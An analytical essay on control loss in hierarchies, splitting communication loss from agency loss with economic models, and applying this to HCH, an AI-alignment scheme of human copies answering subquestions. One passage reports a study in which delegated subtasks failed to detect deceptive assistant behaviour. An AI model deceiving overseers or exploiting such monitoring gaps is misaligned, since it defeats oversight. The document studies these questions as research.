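# Communication loss and agency loss in hierarchies: how much remains when everyone shares the same goals

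## Control loss in a hierarchy and the question of identical copies

Control loss is the share of a superior's intentions that subordinates do not carry out. Economists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly to explain why firms do not grow without limit, but it arises wherever one person sets a task and others, several levels down, do the work. It has two broad causes: messages lose or change content on the way, and the people who receive them have their own goals.

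Suppose the chief executive of a hospital group wants patients to see a specialist within six weeks of their doctor's referral, without shortening appointments. She tells the director of one hospital, who tells the head of the eye department, who tells the clinic manager, who tells the clerk who books appointments, four levels below the top. The instruction can go wrong along the way even though everyone means well. The director has ten other matters to pass on, so he leaves out the part about appointment length and says that waiting times have to come down. The clinic manager takes "waiting times" to mean the minutes people spend in the waiting room. The clerk follows the instruction as she hears it and spaces the appointments further apart. The waiting room empties, but patients now wait longer for an appointment than before.

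Now suppose that every message arrives intact. The head of department knows what the chief executive wants, but his budget depends on the number of operations, so he keeps his staff in the operating theatre and lets the clinic's waiting list grow. The clinic manager wants a promotion, so she removes the patients who have waited longest from the list and asks them to get a new referral letter, which makes the figures reported up the hierarchy look excellent.

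The first story is an example of communication loss, the control loss that would remain if every member shared the top's goals but messages stayed as limited as they are. The second is an example of agency loss, the further loss that arises because subordinates act or report to pursue their own goals. Patients wait too long in either case, and a chief executive who learned of the waits only from patients' complaints might be unable to tell which kind of loss had caused them.

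### Williamson's model

The economist Oliver Williamson set out the standard way to calculate control loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He was prompted by a lecture in which his fellow economist Kenneth Boulding suggested that the heads of large authoritarian organisations probably operate in "purely imaginary worlds" because the picture that reaches them from below is so false. Williamson's basic quantity is α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, as quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015). It lies between 0 and 1 and can fairly be called "per-layer fidelity".

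The rest of the model is a tree. One person sits at the top and directs s subordinates, each of whom directs s more, and so on down to level n, where s^(n−1) production workers do the actual work. The number s is the span of control. An order from the top crosses n − 1 boundaries before it reaches a worker, and if each boundary lets through a fraction α of what arrives, the cumulative control is

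A = α^(n−1).

With α = 0.9 and five levels, the useful share of output is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A firm where each manager supervises five people would employ 625 production workers and get the useful output of 410.

The multiplication assumes that an order garbled by the first manager will not be corrected by chance further down, so the second manager's error rate applies only to what the first passed on correctly. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, the first step preserves 90% and the second preserves 95%, which leaves 85.5%. They consider this obvious, though other economists have disputed it.

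Williamson used the formula to find the best size for a firm. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version. Useful output is (αs)^(n−1), so a new level multiplies the workforce by s but wastes a further part of everyone's effort. It also adds managers, and pay rises by a factor β with each step up. If P is the price of a unit of output net of materials and w₀ a production worker's wage, the firm picks the n that maximises

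P(αs)^(n−1) − w₀ Σ s^(i−1) β^(n−i),

where the sum runs over the levels i from 1 to n. As long as α is below 1 there is a finite best n, and as α approaches 1 the best size goes to infinity. The answer is very sensitive to α. Take a span of five, a pay ratio of 1.5 and a product worth three times a worker's wage (the figures are only for illustration). With α = 0.9 the best number of levels is a little over seven. With α = 0.95 it is nearly fifteen.

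Flattening the hierarchy reduces the number of handovers, but more is lost at each one. In a fuller version of the model, Williamson let α fall as s rises, because a manager with more subordinates has less time for each.

### One number for two causes

Mookherjee points out that Williamson's model does not explain why α is less than 1, and that this single parameter reflects both communication problems and incentive problems.

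Williamson's arguments for control loss were nearly all about communication. He cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments in serial reproduction, in which people pass a message along a chain, each working only from the previous version. The message comes out badly changed, although the participants think they have passed on everything that matters. Williamson also argued that a chief executive who was fully occupied before the firm grew cannot take in the new units' reports on top of everything she knew before, so she gives up detail for breadth. Her instructions to each unit become less detailed for the same reason, and they cross one more level. None of this requires anyone's goals to differ from hers. In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reproduce, Williamson said that control loss exists even when the subordinates' objectives are "perfectly consonant"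 with those of their superiors, and all the more when they are not.

That sentence contains the distinction between communication loss and agency loss, but Williamson did not include it in his algebra. A firm whose employees are loyal but confused can have the same α as one whose employees understand their instructions and cheat. Later economists mostly studied one kind of loss or the other. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, divides the earlier research on "loss of control" into studies of lost information, where he puts Williamson, and studies of shirking, where he puts Calvo and Wellisz (1978). His own model concerns a third problem, work that two people both do because nobody coordinated them. This waste occurs even though he assumes no conflict of interest.

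An organisation also probably does not have a single α. William Ouchi, in *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control over output with control over behaviour (roughly, judging people by their results and watching how they work). Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, and Ouchi attributed this to local conditions. If he is right, some of what looks like lost control is managers adapting sensibly to circumstances that people at the top cannot see, and a measure of α that counts every departure from the boss's habits as a failure will be too low.

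Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to isolate the loss that motives don't cause. They simulated one superior and one subordinate in a relationship they call "sincere", meaning that the subordinate neither cheats nor shirks. The superior gives the best orders her information allows. Noise garbles them slightly, and the subordinate acts on what he understood. She then asks him for information, and he answers honestly, but noise affects both the request and the answer. She bases her next orders on what she has learned. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently. It also collapsed in the other two when the researchers extended them.

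I would not want to lean on that collapse.

The researchers built the noise into the simulation themselves. In an earlier version, where answer quality was proportional to request quality, control fluctuated but never collapsed. The collapse appeared once they raised that relation to the power of 1.2, reasoning that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The simulation shows how a loss between two entirely honest people could become self-reinforcing, but it doesn't estimate how large such a loss is in a real organisation.

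### HCH, a tree of copies

The same problem comes up in an unusually pure form in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an idealised process called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A human answers a question with the help of copies of the same human, who can consult further copies.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives an example in which a person, H, has fifteen minutes to answer "What is 351 × 5019?" She writes down a subquestion, "What is 300 × 5019?", and perhaps a second one for 51 × 5019. Each subquestion goes to a separate copy of H, who has fifteen minutes of her own and sees only that subquestion. A copy who cannot answer at once may split her subquestion again, say into 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and wait for the results. Each answer goes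 back to whoever asked for it. H then adds 1,505,700 to 255,969 and returns 1,761,669.

Ought limits the total number of calls to H, and HCH is the case where that limit goes to infinity. In the abstract version, every subanswer arrives instantly. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the fifteen minutes given to the person at the top, which would make it pointless. Multiplication is a toy example. Ought has in mind tasks more like reading a book and explaining why a character acted as he did, or deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good.

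The copies have the same past and character, but they can't read each other's current thoughts, so each copy depends on the one above her to write down whatever she needs to know about the larger task. In the basic scheme, the copies cannot even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could give the list to the first person. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A copy can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Pointers make a great deal of material available to everyone, but a copy with fifteen minutes still has to judge which ones are worth opening.

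*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on tasks where nobody can supply an external measure of success. A human identifies subquestions and combines subanswers with the system's help, and the system learns from what the human produces. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that HCH is the limit of one form of this training, and that it is attractive because it consists entirely of humans. Its designers can control what those humans do, so they can hope that all the "optimization power", the pressure that pushes answers towards one outcome and away from others, comes from people. Hubinger worries that it could instead come from something like memetic selection, where an idea spreads through the tree because it is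 catchy. He grants that the humans might still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

A tree like this has no wages, promotions or departmental budgets, and Ought's rule for each copy is to return whatever is most helpful to the one who asked. Ought still warns that the computation may break down even when no copy can see a mistake in her own work, because no copy sees the whole. A similar failure has occurred with language models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A conflict of goals isn't needed to explain this failure.

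### How much of 1 − α is left?

HCH fits Williamson's terms fairly well. The number of subquestions corresponds to s, the depth of the tree is n, and each handover has some fidelity α. Unlike in Williamson's model, everyone in HCH is supposed to want the same thing. This is an extra assumption, because copies don't necessarily share goals. Two copies of a vain man want different things if each wants the credit for himself. If we grant the assumption, agency loss is zero by definition, and the question is how much of the per-layer loss, 1 − α, remains.

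Small differences here matter a good deal in a deep tree. Let c be the fraction of the per-layer loss that is communication loss. If shared goals remove the rest and change nothing else, fidelity per layer rises from α to 1 − c(1 − α). Starting from α = 0.9, and keeping Williamson's assumption that losses multiply, the arithmetic gives:

| Fraction of per-layer loss due to communication (c) | Fidelity per layer with shared goals | Control left over 5 levels | Control left over 10 levels |
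|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 66% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 81% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 96% | 91% |

The values of c are hypothetical. "Change nothing else" is also a strong condition, since people who trust one another may well write and read messages differently from people who do not.

Nobody can build a tree of copies of one person, so the evidence on c is indirect. Economists have models of teams, whose members share one goal but hold different information, and these can be compared with models in which goals conflict. Information theory gives limits on what honest messengers can preserve over a noisy chain. Psychologists have studied people trying to pass a message on faithfully, which comes close to isolating communication loss, though the people are strangers rather than copies. Field studies examine real organisations with real stakes, but communication loss and agency loss occur together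 there. Alignment researchers have had cooperating volunteers answer questions in pieces, and the researchers disagree about whether the problems of ordinary institutions would carry over to HCH. Language-model agents running on one model are the closest thing to identical copies that anyone can test, though they copy a model rather than a person.

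## How to divide the loss between communication and agency

The simplest way to separate the two causes is to write per-layer fidelity as a product,

α = c·g,

where c is the fraction of a superior's intentions that survives the message, and g is the fraction of what arrives that survives the subordinate's own goals. (In the table above, c stood for a share of the loss. From here on it is a fidelity, like α.) If a clinic manager understands 95% of what her head of department wants and carries out about 95% of what she understands, α is about 0.9.

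Shared goals set g to 1 and leave c unchanged. With α = 0.9 and c = 0.95, this cuts the loss over four handovers from 34% to 19%, as in the second row of that table. Those figures cover only communication down the hierarchy. In most organisations, and in HCH, information also has to come back up, such as a sales report or the answer to a subquestion. If answers return through the same four handovers with the same fidelity, the hierarchy with shared goals loses 1 − 0.95⁸, which is 34% again, while one with conflicting goals would lose 57%. With these numbers, removing every conflict of goals helps about as much as halving the number of handovers.

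The product assumes that c and g are independent, but how well people understand each other probably depends partly on whether they want the same things. A head of department who distrusts the clinic manager may send her rules without the reasons. A manager who dislikes an instruction benefits if it is vague, because she can claim to have misread it. A subordinate who wants a bigger budget will slant his figures, and a superior who knows this will discount them. In all these cases the conflict of goals changes what the messages convey, so part of what looks like a low c is due to g.

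### Three values

One way to define communication loss and agency loss without assuming they are independent is to compare three versions of the same organisation, with the same people, skills and working hours, and value each outcome by the goals of those at the top.

In the first version everyone shares the top's goals and knows everything that anyone in the organisation knows. Call its value V₁. In the second, everyone shares the top's goals, but messages are as limited as they really are, and people use them as well as they can. This is the team optimum, V₂, which the economic theory of teams tries to calculate. The third version is the organisation as it stands, with limited messages and conflicting goals, and its value is V₃. Then

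communication loss = V₁ − V₂,
agency loss = V₂ − V₃.

The two gaps always add up to the total, V₁ − V₃, however much the causes affect each other. If a subordinate writes a vague report because he has something to hide, the resulting loss is correctly counted in the second gap, as agency loss, even though a reader of the report would see only bad communication.

Skills should stay the same in all three versions. A clinic manager who can't draw up a rota will then get it wrong in each one, so her mistakes don't add to either gap. The same goes for a copy of H who fully understands her subquestion but would need an hour of thought to answer it.

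The definition depends on a choice of order, though. It goes from V₁ to V₃ by limiting the messages first and then adding the conflict. Starting from the real organisation, this means aligning goals first and then lifting the limit on messages. One could equally well lift the limit first, which would give different shares.

### A subordinate who wants slightly too much

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this the Crawford–Sobel model, and they call its messages "cheap talk" because sending them doesn't directly affect either party's payoff.

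Suppose the head of a hospital's eye department knows the right budget for a new clinic, θ, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars). The hospital's director doesn't know θ, but she sets the actual budget, a. She wants it to be right, so her loss is (a − θ)². The department head wants a little more than the right budget, so his loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is his bias. Let b be 0.05, or $50,000. This example is close to the typical application in Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), where the sender is biased towards extra spending on a public project.

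If the director believed whatever figure he gave her, he would add $50,000. She knows this, so she can't trust a precise figure. A rough figure can still be credible, because the smallest available lie may be too large to benefit him. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives an example where θ can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ and the bias is 3/16. If the receiver trusted him, a sender whose true state is 0 would claim ¼, because that misses his ideal by 1/16 while the truth misses it by 3/16. With a bias below ⅛, he would tell the truth, because claiming ¼ would miss his ideal by more than the truth does.

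When θ can take any value, the sender can always shade his report slightly, so complete honesty cannot be sustained. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing behaviour alone) the sender divides the range of θ into intervals and reveals only which interval θ is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces the original proof that such equilibria exist, which contained incorrect statements, but the theorem itself is correct.

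Now limit the messages too. The hospital's budget form has two boxes, "small" and "large", and the head of department can tick only one. Say he ticks "small" when θ is below some cutoff x. The director's best response to each box is the average θ it stands for, which is x/2 for "small" and (1 + x)/2 for "large". When θ is exactly x, he has to be indifferent between the boxes, so his ideal budget, x + b, must lie halfway between her two responses:

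x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.4, or $400,000. He ticks "small" for values up to the cutoff and gets $200,000, and he ticks "large" for values above it and gets $700,000. At the cutoff he would like $450,000, which is $250,000 away from both amounts.

To find the director's expected loss, take an interval of length L. The chance that θ falls in it is L, and the average squared distance from its midpoint is L²/12, so the interval contributes L³/12. The two intervals have lengths 0.4 and 0.6:

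(0.4³ + 0.6³)/12 = 0.28/12 = 0.0233.

This is the total loss, because a fully informed director would lose nothing.

### Removing the causes in a different order

When the goals are aligned (b = 0), the cutoff moves to 0.5, the intervals are equal, and the loss is 2 × 0.5³/12, or 0.0208. This remaining loss is communication loss, and it makes up 89% of the total. The other 0.0025, or 11%, is agency loss.

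Now go back to the biased head of department and lift the message limit first, by replacing the two boxes with a blank page. Wolitzky derives the rule for the cutoffs, θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b, which means that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. If the first of N intervals has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum has to equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N can be no larger than the biggest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.05 that number is three. The intervals have lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the loss is

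(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12 = 0.0159.

So the blank page saves the director only 0.0074. By this order communication accounts for 32% of the loss, and agency for 68%.

| Director's expected loss | Two messages | Any number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Goals shared | 0.0208 | 0 |
| Head of department biased by 0.05 | 0.0233 | 0.0159 |

The head of department has a whole page to write on but tells the director only which of three ranges the budget falls in. *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions* (2021) makes the general point that a biased sender must hide information in equilibrium even though nothing restricts what he can send. An outsider who saw these reports might well attribute their vagueness to poor writing rather than to the sender's bias.

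Both calculations assume that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky shows that with squared losses both sides prefer it, since the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b². The head of department would also be better off if he could commit to honesty. His bias makes the director's decisions less accurate and gets him no extra money on average, because she adjusts for it.

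The percentages apply only to this example, and they change quickly with the size of the bias. With two messages, the director loses 1/48 + b² for any bias b up to 0.25, where the head of department's reports become worthless.

| Bias b | Loss with two messages | Loss with any number of messages | Communication's share, goals aligned first | Communication's share, message limit lifted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
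| 0.01 | 0.0209 | 0.0033 | over 99% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.0233 | 0.0159 | 89% | 32% |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 68% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 25% | 0% |

When the bias is 0.10, the head of department has no use for a third message, so a better form would not reduce the director's loss. But if he shared her goals and kept the old form, two thirds of her loss would remain.

We can use the same numbers to check α = c·g. With no message, the director would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.0833. We measure control as the fraction of that loss she avoids. With shared goals and two messages, control is c = 0.75. With a bias of 0.05 and unlimited messages, it is g = 0.81. If the two were independent, control in the real hospital would be 0.75 × 0.81, or 0.61, but it is 0.72. The product is too low here because the causes overlap. Even with unlimited messages, a biased head of department would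 have blurred many of the fine distinctions that the two-box form rules out.

### Splitting the overlap, or choosing an order

Alone, the message limit would cause a loss of 0.0208 and the bias a loss of 0.0159. Together they cause a loss of 0.0233, which is 0.0134 less than the sum. This difference is the overlap, or interaction, between the two causes. The cause removed first is credited only with the loss that disappears while the other is still present, so the cause removed last is assigned the larger share.

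We can avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend this for economic models in which causes interact, in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. The method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here, each cause is treated as a player. Communication gets the average of 0.0208 and 0.0074, which is 0.0141, or 61% of the loss. Agency gets the average of 0.0025 and 0.0159, which is 0.0092, or 39%. With two causes, this method splits the interaction equally between them.

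Audoly and colleagues list four properties that, together, only this division has. The contributions add up to the total, the order of removal makes no difference, a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles them. These are good reasons to use the average to decide how much blame each cause deserves.

Identical copies already share the same goals, so the relevant loss is the one that remains while messages are still limited. In the example, this loss is 0.0208, the figure from aligning goals first. The average, 0.0141, is not the loss in any hospital that could exist. It averages over the hospital where goals agree and one where the head of department is still biased but has a blank page, and the second case has no counterpart in HCH.

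A director considering a new budget form should use the other order. She can't change what her head of department wants, so she can gain at most 0.0074. A figure for "the share of loss due to communication" from a study of better forms or software in ordinary firms will usually measure this kind of gain. If causes overlap as they do here, it will understate the loss that would remain among copies.

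### Compression and translation

Communication loss has two parts. Compression loss occurs because the message contains less than the sender knows, and translation loss occurs because the receiver reads the message differently from how the sender meant it. In the hospital that kept its patients waiting, the director caused compression loss by leaving out the instruction about appointment length, and the clinic manager caused translation loss by taking "waiting times" to mean minutes in the waiting room.

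The two-box form can produce both compression loss and translation loss. Suppose the head of department has no bias and ticks "large" whenever the right budget is above $500,000. The director has dealt with other heads of department and assumes that he ticks it from $400,000 upwards. So she budgets $200,000 for "small" and $700,000 for "large", when the right averages are $250,000 and $750,000. Each budget is $50,000 too low, which adds a translation loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 to the compression loss of 0.0208, for a total expected loss of 0.0233.

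She lost the same amount to the biased head of department, and she sets the same two budgets. Nobody can tell from the total loss or her decisions which man she is dealing with. To find out, someone would have to check which box he ticks when the right budget is $450,000.

The team optimum assumes that both sides read messages the same way. Where they don't, V₂ has to be lowered to what people with shared goals would achieve with the same misreadings. Otherwise the loss from misreading would count as agency loss. In the extreme case messages mean nothing, and Sobel points out that this can happen even when interests are identical. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose his words with care, and if he chooses them at random, she is right to ignore them, so neither can fix the problem alone.

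*Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (2021) notes that two people with the same objective but different prior beliefs face a game, in which each has to think strategically about the other, rather than a team problem. For instance, a head of department who thinks the director underestimates how common cataracts are might exaggerate his figures so that she sets the budget they would both want if she knew what he knows. His report is misleading, but he shares her goal, so the damage is communication loss. Copies of one person have an advantage here because they start with the same beliefs and later differ only because they have read different things.

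Copies should have an advantage with translation in general. A copy who reads a subquestion has the same vocabulary and habits of speech as the copy who wrote it, so she will probably understand it if the words are enough to determine what the writer meant. If she doesn't, the most likely reason is compression, meaning that the writer left part of what she had in mind unstated. A shared past doesn't help prevent this and may even make it worse, because people who expect to be understood may write less.

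### A test for doubtful cases

A single piece of behaviour is often hard to classify as communication loss or agency loss. A useful test is to give the person the full purpose and context of the task, without using up any time, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the limits on the message were at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, and the person understands everything and is able to do better, the cause is a goal of her own.

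Suppose a couple asks H whether the village hall can host a wedding dinner for 150 people. H sends a copy the subquestion "How many people can the village hall hold?" The copy looks up the fire certificate and answers 200, which is correct for people standing up. With tables there is room for only 120, but H sees that 200 is more than 150 and tells the couple to go ahead. If the copy had seen the original question, she would have reported the figure for a seated dinner, because that is what she would want to know herself. The loss is therefore communication loss, even though the copy may look lazy or pedantic. More precisely, it is compression loss, since H left out the word "dinner". If H had written "for a dinner" and the copy had imagined a buffet, it would have been translation loss.

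Now suppose another copy has to read a thirty-page contract with the caterer and report anything that could raise the price. She has time to finish it, but she stops at page ten because contracts bore her, and reports that she found nothing. If she thought it was a routine check, and would have kept reading had she known that the couple had no money to spare, this too is communication loss. If she knew that and still stopped, it is agency loss. Alignment researchers disagree about whether she would also hold back a clause that contradicted an answer she had already given.

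The test is better at sorting single acts than at measuring shares. Supplying the context lifts the message limit but leaves goals unchanged, so adding up the results over a whole organisation would give the split from the second order of removal, which put agency at 68% in the hospital. A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that goals agree. A clinic manager who has been using a vague instruction as an excuse may start to comply once she has the purpose in writing. To distinguish her from a manager who was merely confused, someone would have to give the original vague instruction to a person who certainly shares the top's goals and see what that person does.

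For copies of H, the second test amounts to assuming that they all want the same thing. The bored copy shows that this is a demanding assumption. She may want the couple to have a good wedding as much as H does, but she is the only one who has to sit through the boring reading. A tree of copies avoids agency loss only if each copy will read to page thirty to find an answer that another copy needs.

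## Economic models with shared goals and with conflicting goals

Economists mostly explain waste in organisations by conflicting goals, as when workers shirk, managers pad their budgets, and divisions haggle over prices. Foss and Weber point out in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat* that even transaction cost economics, which Williamson later built, treats opportunism as the main problem and people's limited ability to process information as a supporting one. A reader of this literature could easily conclude that an organisation whose members all wanted the same thing would have no inefficiency, and Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, has made that claim in the debate about HCH.

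In economic theory, shared goals do not remove all of an organisation's losses. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys models in which everyone has a common purpose and the organisation still falls short, because talking, writing, reading and thinking take time and energy. But economists built these models for firms that pay wages and employ different kinds of people. In the idealised HCH tree, copies cost nothing and are all alike, so losses that come from the price of labour or from differences between people might vanish there, even though shared goals alone would not remove them.

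### Two people with one goal

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams from the 1950s onwards. In their model, the world is in some state x. Each team member i sees a signal that depends on x and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action. All members want to maximise the expected value of the same payoff, which depends on x and on everyone's actions. For a given set of signals, the theorist looks for the rules that maximise this expected value. The maximum is the team optimum, called V₂ above.

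When all members share a goal, giving one of them better information can never lower the payoff, because she could always ignore it. The shared goal also means that, at the optimum, no member can raise the payoff by changing only her own rule. If the payoff is smooth and concave in the actions, any set of rules that no member can improve alone is optimal, so one can find the optimum by checking one member at a time.

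For an example with two people, take the manager of an eye clinic and the manager of a ward, who both want next Monday's operations to go well. The clinic usually has 40 patients who need an operation, with a standard deviation of 10. The clinic manager sees the actual number, θ, and books a operations. The ward manager prepares a′ beds. Their common loss is

(a − θ)² + k(a′ − a)²,

where k is the importance of having the right number of beds, relative to that of operating on the right number of patients. She emails him her figure, but he reads it in time only with probability p. Otherwise he prepares for the usual 40, and she can't tell which has happened.

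If θ differs from 40 by d and she adjusts her bookings by a fraction r of that difference, the expected loss is (1 − r)²d² + k(1 − p)r²d². The best fraction is

r = 1/(1 + k(1 − p)),

which leaves an average loss of 10² × k(1 − p)/(1 + k(1 − p)). This is one piece of a formula that Dessein and Prat (2015), in *Attention in Organizations*, give for any number of people, based on a model by Dessein and Santos.

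If k is 1 and p is 0.8, then r is 5/6, so she books only 50 patients when 52 need an operation. The average loss is 16.7, compared with 20 if she always booked everyone and zero if he read every email. She is right to turn two patients away on purpose, though an outsider might think she cares more about a quiet Monday than about her patients.

The loss grows with the number of people who have to fit in with her. If she has ten colleagues to inform, each with the same chance of missing the email, r falls to one third. She books 44 operations for the 52 patients, so she makes little use of what she knows, and the average loss is 66.7. Adding colleagues wouldn't help even if their labour were free, because she would have more people to inform. Dessein and Santos's remedy is to give people broader, less specialised jobs, which they find helps most where local conditions vary a lot. Replacing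 the ward manager with a copy of the clinic manager wouldn't help. The copy would know that 40 is the usual number, but the ward manager already knows that, and only the email contains the figure for this Monday.

A team can also choose whom to listen to. In later work that Dessein and Prat describe, an organisation has a fixed amount of attention to divide among people with equally important tasks. When attention is scarce and coordination matters enough, the organisation should give all its attention to one person, or a few, and have the rest follow standard procedures. This is because listening to someone is worth more if she acts on what she knows, and she can do that without disrupting coordination only if others are listening. But the result depends on how attention turns into understanding. If each extra minute provides another noisy observation of the same quantity, an equal split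 is always best. Either way, a copy of H with fifteen minutes to read several long answers has to decide how to divide that time, even if everyone shares the same goals.

### When everyone makes the same mistakes

Prat showed in 2002 that whether a team benefits from having identical members depends on whether their actions are complements or substitutes. If it matters most that everyone does the same thing, as in an army, the team should consist of people who see the world the same way, because an error that everyone shares does less damage than a mixture of errors. If the members are searching for something, the team does better with people who see the world differently, because one may find what another has missed.

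Sameness hurts when people check each other's work. Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of screening projects, both of which Garicano and Prat discuss. In a hierarchy, every evaluator must approve a project, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two evaluators make independent errors, a hierarchy would approve 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad, and a polyarchy would approve 96% and 51%. The organisation can choose between them according to whether it would rather avoid rejecting good projects or approving bad ones.

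Two evaluators who always make the same mistakes approve 80% and 30% under either rule, so adding the second, or a thousand more, makes no difference. Copies of H who receive the same question and the same documents are close to this case. H can partly get around this by giving them different documents or asking them to argue opposite sides, but she can't get the independent judgement of someone with a different past, which makes the copies' free labour less valuable.

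### The time it takes to read

Team theory can compare the benefits of different information, but not the costs. In the 1990s, economists began to model these costs directly. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) represents managers as processors with limited capacity and measures an organisation's efficiency by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

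The basic task is to add up numbers, such as the sales of many shops. A manager takes one period to read a number, or a colleague's subtotal, and add it in. A single manager therefore adds four numbers in four periods. If two managers take two numbers each, and one then adds in the other's subtotal, they finish in three periods but do five periods of work in total. In this quickest arrangement, the manager at the top also reads some raw data, because she would otherwise sit idle while waiting for reports.

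Unlimited staff would not eliminate the delay. After one period a manager's total covers one number. In each later period she can add a colleague's subtotal no larger than her own, so the total covers at most 2, 4, 8 and so on. With any number of managers, adding N numbers therefore takes at least 1 + log₂N periods, or 11 for a thousand numbers and 21 for a million. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, calls this the "iron law of delay". He also reports that between a third and a half of employees in American firms, or even more, process information or support people who do. Free copies would remove that expense but not the delay, which HCH avoids only because its abstract version assumes that subanswers arrive instantly.

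Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, also start from the time people need to absorb messages, but in their model people get faster by specialising in one kind of information. If specialising saves more time than communicating takes, several people should work together, though they should still delegate only when they are overloaded. In Garicano and Prat's version, two juniors read two numbers each and a third manager reads both subtotals. The batch takes four periods to finish and six periods of work in total. This is no quicker than one person working alone, but the juniors can start a new batch every two periods.

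Copies of H can't gain speed in this way. They all start with the same memories, so each copy needs the same amount of time to understand a hospital budget. Somebody could keep one copy running and give her only budgets, but she would then no longer be identical to the rest.

The delay can do more harm when the world changes in the meantime. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied managers who have to make a new forecast every period from data that keep arriving. Reading a subordinate's report leaves a manager less time for current data. In an example they give, a report is always worth less than one fresh observation, so each decision should come from one manager working alone, even though managers cost nothing. They compare this to a manager who would rather read today's newspaper than listen to a summary of the past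 five days' news. The organisation loses all the information that nobody has time to include, and adding managers can't recover any of it.

In all these models, managers pass on subtotals, which are short yet contain everything the next manager needs to know about the underlying numbers. Few real reports summarise their data so completely. Suppose a hospital director wants the median wait of all her patients, and two clinics with three patients each report their own medians. If the waits are 1, 2 and 3 weeks at one clinic and 7, 8 and 9 at the other, the clinics report 2 and 8, and the overall median is 5. If the patient who waited 3 weeks had waited 6, the clinics would still report 2 and 8, but the overall median would be 6.5. Radner's results therefore give the delay for tasks that people can summarise without loss, but they do not measure compression loss.

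### Passing hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) is about a different scarce resource, knowledge. Learning to solve a kind of problem takes effort, and someone who can't solve a problem usually can't tell who could. In Garicano's solution, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who solve rarer ones and pass on what they can't solve.

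Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them. A specialist who needs a tenth of a day to answer each question can serve 50 workers, who send her ten questions a day. If she solves nine of the ten, the 51 people together solve 49 problems a day. One problem remains unsolved, and the specialist spends all her time answering questions.

Free labour would remove the cost of the specialist's time. But if she were identical to the workers, she could solve only the same 80% of problems and would fail at all ten questions they ask her. The group would solve 40 problems a day, as it would without her. Asking upward is useful only because people know different things. A copy of H who can't read a balance sheet gains nothing by asking another copy, except the fifteen minutes the other could spend looking it up.

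By the definitions used here, ignorance that everyone shares is not communication loss, because perfect messages would not reduce it. The time that a firm of different experts spends finding the right expert does count as communication loss. Copies never have to do this search, but when one copy doesn't know something, none of the others do either.

### Codes

*Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2007), by Crémer, Garicano and Prat, studies the words people use to communicate. Garicano and Prat explain a simple version with a salesman who hears about a customer's problem and an engineer who has to solve it. Problems lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the salesman has only two words for them, one for problems below some cutoff and one for those above. The engineer then searches the range that the word covers, and the work this takes is equal to the range's width.

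If all problems are equally common, the best cutoff is ½ and the average cost is 0.5. If problems near 1 are the most common, with density 2z at point z, the best cutoff rises to 0.608 and the average cost falls to 0.472. The word for problems above the cutoff is then both more frequent and more precise than the other word. In general, a good code uses more precise words for more frequent events.

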